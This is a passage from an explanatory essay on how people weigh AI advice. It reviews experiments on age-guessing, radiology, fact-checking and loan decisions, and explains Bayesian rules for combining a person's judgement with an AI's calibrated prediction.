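The age-guessing experiment and the puzzles have similar figures on this measure, even though people hardly ever copied the AI's percentage exactly in the first and followed the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time in the second. The similarity is partly a coincidence. The figure is low for the puzzles because people left the chat closed on nearly half of them, and low for the faces partly because a calibrated AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The chatbots in the other experiments gave their wrong answers with explanations or without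 any sign of doubt.

The loss was largest for the film questions, where people also had the least basis for judging the advice. People can check a puzzle answer by doing the arithmetic, but they cannot work out a film detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Without the chatbot, participants in one of the film experiments rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, compared with 65 for people who solved the puzzles alone. Confidence in one's own answer may therefore explain more of the variation than the type of AI does. The comparison can only suggest this, because the experiments also differed in their participants, payments and chatbot wording.

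### Money, feedback and time pressure

Paying people for accuracy made them follow wrong advice less often. In the last film experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people who saw the chatbot's answer, these payments raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. People without the chatbot were right 27% of the time with or without the payments. The payments therefore improved accuracy by making people more willing to disregard the chatbot, not by making them better at film trivia.

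They were still far too willing to answer. Under that payment rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People who saw the chatbot's answers declined 7% of the time, so they were wrong about 79% of the time and lost an average of 6.5 cents per question. People without the chatbot declined 39% of the time and lost less than 1 cent. The stakes were only 10 cents, and larger ones might close more of the gap.

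In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. From this feedback, they could also gradually learn how accurate the chatbot was. Among those who opened the chat, the rate of following wrong answers fell from 80% to 58%, and the rate of following correct ones rose from 88% to 92%. People became more selective, whereas telling them only that the chatbot was often wrong might have lowered both rates.

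Much of this apparent resistance to bad advice may come from better puzzle-solving. Every participant did one puzzle without a chatbot, where the rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. Wrong advice reduced accuracy to 30.7% in the ordinary group and 45.5% in the rewarded group, so both groups lost about 28% to 29% of their right answers. People who try harder get more answers right on their own, so they override wrong advice more often even if it is just as persuasive. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

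Time pressure did not make people use the chatbot more in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chat slightly less often than those with unlimited time (50% of puzzles against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72% against 75%). They followed its correct answers less often (67% against 80%), perhaps because reading and typing used up the 30 seconds. However, chance could explain why following fell more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

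### Explanations and conflicts of interest

Half of the participants in the pension experiment saw a short paragraph of reasons with the AI's portfolio. Final choices reflected 41% of the difference between the two portfolios with the paragraph and 32% without it. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 400 people, and the data are compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one. The paragraphs mostly repeated information from the table of products, such as which products had high returns and which had low risk. Reasons that gave people new information might have had a larger effect.

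A warning about the adviser's motives had no detectable effect either. In one version of the fund experiment, investors were told that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make people sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors who got the warning chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who didn't. When it promoted the better fund, 90.0% of investors with the warning and 87.2% without it chose that fund.

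The warning did not tell investors which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they knew the advice might be biased but not whether it was. The fees were also hard to compare without help. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points. But it does rule out the effect a regulator would want from disclosure, which is that most people stop following bad advice.

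### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

The chatbots in these experiments always gave an answer. Developers can also build systems that withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, which might change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. People chose first, then read the AI's recommendation and could switch.

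One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI gave advice only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions that group saw "No advice available." The researchers picked those two at random so that the remaining advice was no better than the first group's. On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation for a good option that they had not chosen. Accepting the advice meant switching to that option, so acceptance could not be coincidental agreement.

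The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill:

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated skill (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The rise among self-rated experts was large, and the difference between the two groups' responses was unlikely to be due to chance. The fall among everyone else was small and could have been due to chance. The average acceptance rate, weighted by group size, was between 64% and 65% in both conditions, so anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that withholding advice makes no difference.

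Wolczynski and colleagues propose that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing the AI's opinion against their own, and that an AI that sometimes withholds advice spares them some of this effort. Their design allows other explanations. In the group that always received advice, the AI recommended the other good option on the two decisions in question, even to people who had already chosen well. Self-rated experts in that group were therefore contradicted more often for no apparent reason before the final two decisions, which may have made them less willing to follow the AI. The other group had also read that the AI gave advice only when it was likely to help, which is a reason to take its advice seriously even if it never withholds any. Separating these explanations would require a group that reads the same description but always receives advice, and another in which the AI withholds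 advice without explaining why.

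## When is it right to override the AI?

About 40% of the overrides in the age-guessing experiment were right in hindsight, because the AI was wrong about the face, but people couldn't know that when they decided. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information a person has at the time. By that standard, an override is right when the AI's guess and the person's own evidence together favour the opposite of what the AI recommended.

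### Combining two independent opinions

Suppose that half of all faces belong to people over 21, and take 100 faces to which a calibrated AI gives 80%. Of these, 80 belong to people over 21 and 20 to people under 21. Now add a person who can only tell whether a face looks older or younger, and who is right about 70% of the faces in each age group, whatever the AI's guess. Working alone, this person should answer 70% for a face that looks older and 30% for one that looks younger. The 100 faces divide as follows:

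| | Over 21 | Under 21 | Share over 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks older to the person | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| Looks younger to the person | 24 | 14 | 63% |

With the AI's guess on the screen, the right answers are therefore about 90% and 63%. The person should side with the AI even when the face looks younger.

Multiplying odds gives the same results without a table. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 70% is 7 to 3. Their product is 28 to 3, or 90%. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which gives 12 to 7, or 63%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend this rule as a way to learn from other people's opinions. For two probabilities p and q, it is

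combined probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Opinions of 70% and 80% combine to give 90% because the person and the AI have each found a separate reason to think that the face is over 21, and two reasons are stronger evidence than one. Averaging the opinions would give 75%, and an average can never be more extreme than both opinions. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on Dietrich's 2010 result that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying the odds in effect adds the other party's evidence to one's own.

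If the AI puts the chance of "over 21" at 80%, an override is justified only if the person's own evidence favours "under 21" by more than 4 to 1, which means a chance of "over 21" below 20%. More generally, when the two disagree, the person should choose the answer with the higher confidence. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people did this more often after the researchers helped them calibrate their self-confidence. They ended up more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. However, they had already averaged 78% before seeing its suggestions, so the result is weak evidence for the rule.

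The rule also needs a correction when one answer is much more common than the other. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. Multiplying the odds of the two 6.5% opinions would give about 0.5%, because both already include the rarity of the disease and the product counts it twice. Dividing by the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone has looked at the patient, removes the extra count:

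combined odds = AI's odds × person's odds / prior odds

In the age-guessing experiment the prior odds were 1 to 1, so the division changes nothing.

### The cost of misjudging one's own evidence

The rule assumes that people know how much their own evidence is worth. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a face is under 21, which leaves a 10% chance of "over 21". Combining that with the AI's 80% gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%, so the person overrides the AI. But if this person is right only 70% of the time when feeling 90% sure, the evidence supports 30% rather than 10%, and combining it with the AI's 80% gives 63%. Overrides in cases like this will be right only 37% of the time. Under the payment rule in the age-guessing experiment, answering 31% instead of 63% lowers the expected payout from the $5 bonus by about 50 cents.

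Smaller errors in confidence matter too. Caplin and colleagues found that 79.5% of people working alone were overconfident, and that confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points on average. If the AI's guess is 80%, a person should override it only when their own evidence supports an answer below 20%. Someone who is overconfident by ten points will treat evidence for 20% to 30% as evidence for 10% to 20%, and override the AI by mistake. An underconfident person who treats evidence for 10% as evidence for 30% will accept a guess they should override.

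### When the person and the AI share evidence

The person and the AI in the example made their errors independently. In practice they often look at the same photograph or X-ray, and if both notice the same smooth skin, multiplying their odds counts that skin twice. Shared evidence should count once, just as the rarity of a disease should. With even prior odds, and if the shared and separate pieces of evidence are themselves independent, this means dividing by the odds that the shared evidence alone would give:

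combined odds = AI's odds × person's odds / odds from shared evidence

For an AI guess of 80% and a person whose own answer would be 70%, the best answer depends on what they share:

| What they share | Answer from shared evidence alone | Best combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 90% |
| Some of the evidence | 60% | 86% |
| Everything the person used | 70% | 80% (exact copy) |
| Everything the AI used | 80% | 70% (ignore the AI) |

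If the AI has already fully used everything the person can see, the person should copy its number exactly, however strongly they feel about the face. In Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, someone who can tell which of two sources already uses all of the other's information loses nothing by following that source. A person who instead multiplies their own odds by the AI's can end up overriding the AI because of evidence that its guess already reflects.

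People have reason to depart from the AI's number when they have information it lacks, as radiologists often do. The AI in Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used only chest X-rays, while the 227 radiologists in the experiment could also read the clinical history of some of their patients. The history can help explain an opaque patch on an X-ray, which may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and its absence makes cancer more likely. Giving radiologists the history brought their probability estimates about 4% closer to the verdicts of a panel of five experts.

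The same data show that the information radiologists and the AI had overlapped only partly. Among patients with similar AI probabilities, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to those the panel judged to have the condition, so they must have noticed something that the AI's prediction did not reflect. But among patients with the same true status, radiologists also gave higher probabilities when the AI did, so their evidence was not independent of the AI's.

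Two people looking at the same picture may draw different evidence from it. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two people who sort chicks by sex without being able to explain how. Each may respond to different cues in the same chick. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They argue that overlap depends mainly on the field, because a better model that draws on the same sources will pick up familiar and new information in roughly the same proportions. New sensors or access to patient records could change the overlap.

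### How often should people copy the exact number?

People with independent evidence should rarely repeat the AI's number. If the AI's guess is 80%, the right answer is within one point of it only when the person's own evidence supports between about 48% and 52%, which means they have almost no opinion of their own. When the AI's guess is as extreme as 99%, though, anyone whose own evidence supports more than 33% should end up within a point of it.

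A low copying rate is therefore not an error by itself. Most participants in the age-guessing experiment combined the AI's guesses with their own judgement so badly that they would have done better by copying the AI every time. But the best possible answers would still have differed from the AI's whenever a participant had noticed something the AI had missed.

People seldom know how much of their evidence the AI has used, and they can't work it out from the two probability estimates alone. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes pairs of situations that look identical to the person combining the opinions but call for quite different rules. Chen and colleagues calculate how much worse a rule's squared error can be than that of someone who knows exactly how both opinions arose. When the evidence is independent, a good rule keeps this excess below 0.023 even without knowing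 the prior odds. When the evidence may be related in any way, no rule can guarantee an excess below 0.25, and always answering 50% gives as good a guarantee as any other rule. For example, if two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, each must put the chance that the coins match at 50%, although together they have seen enough to be certain.

Calibration does not solve this problem. In a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, along with an AI's probability that a card drawn from the pile was red. The AI was perfectly calibrated for three of the four groups. But the researchers showed one of these three groups too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's estimate implied, and too many when it had less. Seeing few red cards was therefore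 a reason to raise the AI's estimate, the opposite of what people would naturally conclude. When their first guesses were wrong, participants in this group switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points less often than those in groups without this biased selection of cards.

### A formula for measuring the weights people use

Researchers who want to know how people depart from these rules usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds then becomes adding. Agarwal and colleagues use a model of this form, which goes back to work by the economist David Grether in 1980:

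log-odds of the answer = a × log-odds from the AI + b × log-odds from own evidence

The AI's term should include only what its prediction adds to the evidence the person already has. If it does, the right weights are a = 1 and b = 1. For an AI guess of 80% and independent evidence that supports 30%, different weights give these answers:

| Weight on the AI (a) | Weight on own evidence (b) | Answer | Meaning |
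|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% | correct |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46% | underweights the AI |
| 2 | 1 | 87% | overweights the AI |
| 1 | 2 | 42% | overweights own evidence |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% | underweights both |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | exact copy |

The person overrides the AI by mistake in two of these rows, once by giving the AI's guess too little weight and once by giving their own evidence too much. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when a is smaller than b, as they estimate it was for radiologists, and automation bias when a is larger. By that definition, someone who overweights their own evidence also neglects the AI, even with a = 1. Overconfidence has the same effect as a large b. For example, treating evidence worth 30% as if it were worth 10% is equivalent to b = 2.6.

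Kovach and colleagues found that participants changed their answers most when the AI contradicted an extreme first answer. The formula instead implies that the same advice moves an answer most when the person starts near 50%. Advice worth 4 to 1, for example, would move someone from 50% to 80%, but someone at 2.5% only to about 9%. Two other models predicted the participants' answers better than the formula did. Given the AI's accuracy on over-21 and under-21 faces, "More likely Over 21" should multiply the odds by about 2.8, which would take a calibrated 2.5% to about 7%. Participants who started at 2.5% ended at 31.8% on average, a large overreaction unless they realised that their first answers had been far too confident.

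### Why a loss from seeing the AI's prediction reveals an error

A perfect reasoner never does worse on average for seeing the AI's prediction, because they can always ignore it. Amin and colleagues describe this as the value of information never being negative. The reasoner will still do worse on some individual cases. In the age-guessing experiment, seeing the AI's guess made people less accurate on the photographs that the AI got wrong. This does not prove that they reasoned badly, because they could not tell which photographs those were.

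A loss of accuracy is much more revealing when it occurs in cases the person could have recognised. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI was uncertain, radiologists did worse with its prediction than without it. The radiologists could see that the probability was neither high nor low. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored it in those cases, so they must have used it wrongly. They may have combined the evidence badly or been wrong about the AI, and the loss alone does not show which.

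Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who underweight the AI's prediction, and make no other mistake, can never be worse off for seeing it. They adjust their judgment in the right direction but by too little, so if the adjustment changes their decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Underweighting alone therefore can't explain cases where people do worse with the prediction than without it.

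Giving the AI too much weight can do harm. If a person's independent evidence supports 35% and the AI gives 60%, the right combined answer is 45%, but someone who gives the AI double weight gets 55% and abandons the better decision. Counting shared evidence twice can cause the same mistake. A person at 45% who has already considered everything behind the AI's 60% should stay at 45%, but multiplying the odds would again give 55%.

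Ignoring evidence that the person and the AI share can push an answer in the wrong direction. In the radiology experiment, about 15% of the patient records were positive for the conditions studied, so an AI prediction of 30%, taken alone, is evidence of disease. But if a radiologist sees a patch that usually leads the AI to predict 60%, a prediction of 30% is a reason to doubt that the patch means disease, and the radiologist's probability should fall. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologists saw would have moved their probabilities in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

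### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far the cut-off has been 50%, which is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Otherwise, a person should act as if the condition is present when

probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for both a probability that a condition was present and a decision on whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. From these answers, they inferred that the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition. A radiologist with that preference should recommend treatment or follow-up when the probability is above one in three. If they accept an AI's estimate of 40%, they should therefore recommend follow-up, even though the condition is more likely absent than present. If the AI displayed only the verdict "condition absent", they would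 be right to override it even if their own estimate was also 40%.

A bouncer who wants to be 95% sure that someone is an adult before admitting them is acting as if letting in one underage customer were as bad as turning away 19 adults. If the AI gives an 80% chance that someone is an adult, the bouncer would need independent evidence that by itself puts the chance at 83% or higher before letting them in.

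An experiment that records only decisions and scores them at a 50% cut-off would count the bouncer's refusals of such customers as overrides, and as mistakes whenever the customer turned out to be over 21. Agarwal and colleagues also asked for a probability, which distinguishes people who doubt the AI's estimate from people who accept it but fear one kind of mistake more than the other. Researchers must still decide whose weighing of the mistakes to use, because the one-in-three cut-off comes from radiologists' own choices, and a patient or a hospital might weigh a missed condition differently.

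## Why do people override advice that is better than their own judgement?

Overriding an accurate AI can be justified when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. That does not explain the overrides in the age-guessing experiment, because its payment rule treated both kinds of mistake alike. About 60% of those overrides were wrong.

An older explanation is that people dislike algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm aversion* that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both findings can be true, because people may trust an algorithm until they see it fail. But comparing an algorithm with a human adviser does not show whether people give either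 enough weight. Someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a colleague's and still trust their own judgement more than both.

Participants in the age-guessing experiment never learned whether the AI had been right, so they can't have been reacting to its mistakes. Two more recent experiments, one with radiologists and one with amateur fact-checkers, separately measured the weight people gave to an AI's prediction and to their own evidence.

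### The radiology experiment

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. About 60% of the radiologists had worked with AI tools before. For each patient, they estimated the probability that a finding, such as an opaque patch in the lung, was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient's clinical history and the AI's probabilities appeared with the X-ray. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information.

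Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against a panel of five chest specialists. A finding counted as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. To observe the same person judging the same X-ray with and without the AI, the researchers had 33 radiologists in Vietnam read X-rays from 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI's predictions and then with them.

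Before they began, the radiologists read about the AI's performance, saw 50 examples of its output and had to answer questions about it correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% of respondents thought the AI was inaccurate. Ignorance of the tool or open distrust is therefore unlikely to explain what followed.

The AI scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a reader ranks patients with a finding above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88. When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the panel's verdicts, and they took 4% longer. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

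This average combines gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a mid-range one. Their accuracy also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and fell when they had been confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. In the log-odds model, the correct weight is 1 for both, but they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. Second, they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A model with both errors fitted the radiologists' answers much better than models in which they allowed for the overlap.

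Ignoring the overlap would explain the losses when the AI was uncertain. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their probabilities on average, but someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

The researchers sorted the assessments by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent and gave it full weight. The table shows how seeing the prediction changed the average error, which is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict:

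| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change with perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |
| All assessments (weighted average) | 100% | +0.2 points | −7.7 points |

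The average error was about 22 points, so perfect use of the predictions would have removed about a third of it. In practice, a quarter of the assessments improved a lot and the rest got worse by smaller amounts, so the average error stayed about the same.

The two errors also interact. By giving the AI little weight, radiologists lose much of the possible gain in the first row but limit the damage in the third, where trusting the AI more would have moved them further in the wrong direction. Persuading them to give the AI more weight might therefore do little good unless they also learned to allow for the overlap. Amin and colleagues call the failure to allow for it correlation neglect, and make it central to their theory of when AI assistance makes decisions worse.

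### The fact-checking experiment

Two of the same researchers found a different cause when they studied fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements by giving a probability on a slider, and could search the web first. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could also win $20 in a lottery that rewarded accurate probabilities. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. Participants had to show that they understood calibration, and they saw the right answer after every statement.

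People who saw the AI's predictions were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they were right about different statements. When the AI gave a probability near 50%, its answer was no more accurate than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had adopted its answer. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would do at least as well as the AI, on average, at every level of its confidence.

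People could fall short in this way by giving the AI too little weight or their own evidence too much. The researchers couldn't tell which from accuracy alone, so they also needed to know how good people's own evidence was. They estimated this from a second experiment, in which 2,000 new participants each judged some statements with the AI's predictions and some without. For the answers given without the predictions, the researchers checked how often statements rated at, say, 90% were true.

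The researchers then analysed the answers that the same people gave when they could see the AI's prediction. They assumed that stronger evidence for a statement always leads to a higher answer, so among judgements made with the same AI prediction, the one with the tenth-strongest evidence also has the tenth-highest answer. Matching ranks this way shows what answer a given strength of evidence produces when, for example, the AI's prediction is 80%. The calculation allows for people putting in less effort when they see a prediction.

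Participants gave far too much weight to their own evidence and only slightly too little to the AI's. Perfect reasoning would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their underweighting of the AI by 0.1. The raw answers from the first experiment also show the overconfidence. There, 29% of the statements that people called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

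The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis. It assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule, so a minority may have distrusted the AI. But the result is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion as the main cause, because participants saw GPT-4o get about one statement in four wrong and still gave its predictions nearly the right weight.

Lack of effort explains little of the shortfall either. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. Yet seeing the AI's predictions lowered the share of statements people would have judged correctly from their own evidence by only about 0.1 percentage points. The loss was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true.

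### Who should decide which statements?

In the second experiment, the researchers tested five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. Each of the 2,000 participants judged eight statements under each policy. The table adds the AI's accuracy when it decides everything:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact predictions | 72.3% |
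| People decide everything and see one of three simplified predictions | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its predictions | 74.9% |

Answering "true" every time would have been right about 65% of the time, so these differences are larger than they look. If people have to make every decision, showing them the predictions adds more than three points. Once the AI handles the cases it is confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest adds 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Both policies that share the work beat the AI alone, so people still contribute something, but they do so by judging the uncertain statements themselves rather than by weighing the AI's predictions.

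GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026. The researchers assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
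| People decide everything and see its predictions | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people add almost nothing on this task, even when the work is divided between them and the AI in the best way. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points, whereas with GPT-4o it would have raised accuracy slightly. If people keep giving too much weight to their own evidence, their overrides will reduce accuracy more as the AI improves, because more of the answers they reject will be right.

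The 86.4% figure probably understates the AI's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and in 12 of them the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that share is typical, the model makes real mistakes on only about 5% of statements. But the recalculation included no new participants, and people who noticed how rarely the newer model was wrong might override it less often than the 2024 participants would have.

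### Distrust of the AI or overconfidence?

The radiologists appeared to give the AI too little weight, and the fact-checkers appeared to give themselves too much. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky fitted the log-odds model to the fact-checkers' answers, they got a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on the person's own evidence. These weights can lead to nearly the same override as the radiologists'. Take an AI prediction of 80% and independent evidence that supports 30%, with even prior odds. The right answer is 63%, and the two sets of weights give:

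| | Fact-checkers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI / on own evidence | 0.8 / 1.6 | 0.26 / 0.88 |
| Answer | 44% | 40% |
| Answer if the weight on the AI were 1 | 51% | 65% |
| Answer if the weight on own evidence were 1 | 57% | 38% |

Both groups end below 50% and override the AI by mistake, but the same remedy might not work for both. Giving the AI its proper weight would put the radiologists close to the right answer but leave the fact-checkers almost undecided. Correcting the weight they give their own evidence would help the fact-checkers more but make the radiologists slightly worse.

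Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This explanation fits the weights in both experiments, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. For example, the fact-checkers learned that the AI was calibrated and saw after every statement whether the AI had been right, so they had good reason to trust its probabilities. The radiologists had only a description of the AI's past performance and examples of its output, so they may have given it a low weight because of what they knew about it rather than because of their profession.

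The groups also differed in how much their evidence overlapped with the AI's. The fact-checkers' overlapped little, because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not, while the radiologists and CheXpert looked at the same X-ray. When evidence overlaps, giving less weight to the AI's prediction is partly correct, but a model that ignores the overlap can make this look like distrust. The two models that allow for overlap estimate the radiologists' weight on the AI at 0.53 and 0.25, but both fit the data worse than the model that estimates it at 0.26. Overlap might explain some of the difference between the groups, but probably not all of it.

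The researchers also measured people's own evidence differently. The radiologists' weight of 0.88 comes from comparing the answers they gave when they had the AI's help to those they gave without it, so a radiologist who was equally overconfident both times would still get a weight near 1. For the fact-checkers, the researchers first converted the answers into calibrated probabilities, so overconfidence appears as a weight above 1. The first method could have hidden overconfidence among the radiologists, but Agarwal and colleagues report that their results hold when they calibrate the radiologists' answers too.

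Both groups gave their own evidence more weight than the AI's, twice as much for the fact-checkers and more than three times as much for the radiologists. The experiments differ on whether the mistake was in the weight people gave their own evidence or in the weight they gave the AI's.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

If people override an AI because they underestimate it, telling them its accuracy should make them override it less often. Kovach and colleagues tested this in their version of the age-guessing task. They told 188 randomly chosen participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most humans. These participants also saw, with every recommendation, how often the AI was right about people over 21 and about people under 21. The other 189 received no information about its accuracy.

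The two groups changed their answers in much the same way, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the informed group estimated that the AI had been right 68% of the time on average, and the uninformed group estimated 67%. Many participants in the informed group had evidently forgotten the figure they had been given or did not believe it.

Participants also seemed to overrate themselves. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 74 on a scale from 0 ("not confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), but only 62% of those answers were right. A rating of 74 is not strictly a probability. Still, these participants probably underestimated the AI and overestimated themselves, and information about the AI addresses only the first error.

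One of the two models that Kovach and colleagues found to predict people's answers better than the log-odds model is a simple rule. People leave their answer alone if it is already on the side that the AI recommends. If the AI contradicts them, they move 56% of the way towards 50%. Someone who starts at 10% and reads "More likely Over 21" would end at

0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 50% ≈ 32%

Under this rule, people whom the AI contradicts never cross 50%, so every initial disagreement ends in an override. Real participants' accuracy rose after they saw the AI's message, which shows that some did cross. But the rule helps explain how an AI can change people's probabilities a great deal and their decisions much less. People seem to treat a contradiction more as a reason to doubt their answer than as a reason to change it.

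### The same weight in every case

People can also give an AI's advice a reasonable weight on average but the wrong weight in individual cases, because the right weight depends on what the person knows that the AI does not. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people instead average their own prediction and the algorithm's with roughly the same weight every time, which the paper calls naïve advice weighting.

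Suppose a shop manager always averages their own guess with an algorithm's sales forecast. On an ordinary day, the algorithm predicts 100 sales and the manager guesses 140, for no particular reason. The manager settles on 120 and would have done better to copy the algorithm. The next day there is a street festival that the algorithm has no data on. It predicts 100 again, the manager expects 200, and the manager settles on 150 when they should have trusted their own figure. The manager overrides too much on the first day and too little on the second, and no single weight on the forecast would be right for both.

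*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers that reviews this research, reports that Balakrishnan and colleagues found people relied too much on the algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when they were not. Both errors made their predictions worse. The radiologists also erred in both directions. They moved too little towards the AI when it offered new information, and moved towards it even when it repeated what they had already seen. Telling people to trust an AI more, or less, cannot correct both kinds of error.

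### Simpler signals

Designers can change what people see of an AI's prediction instead of teaching them to weigh it correctly. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 professional loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI's percentage score for each applicant. Three other groups saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

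The group with the 50% threshold was the most accurate, beating the group with the exact score by 4 percentage points and the group without AI by 6. It also decided about 7% faster than the group with the exact score. The other two thresholds gave worse results, so the benefit did not come from simplicity alone.

People who underweight an AI's advice can decide better when it gives them less information. Suppose a loan specialist should approve any applicant the AI scores above 50%, but underweights the AI and approves only those above 65%. The specialist wrongly denies the loan when shown a score of 58%. The less precise message "above 50%" covers that applicant and also those who score 80% or 95%. If such applicants repay 75% of the time on average, the message is persuasive enough for the specialist to approve them all. The message is true, and it leads to the right decision without correcting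 the specialist's underweighting of the AI.

The drawback is that the simplified signal hides the difference between 51% and 99%, which matters to someone with useful evidence of their own. The loan specialists had no such evidence, since their judgement did not improve predictions of repayment once the AI's score was known. The simplified signal closed only 40% of the gap between their accuracy with the exact score and the best achievable accuracy. Following the AI every time would have closed all of it, so the specialists must still have been overriding the signal without good reason.

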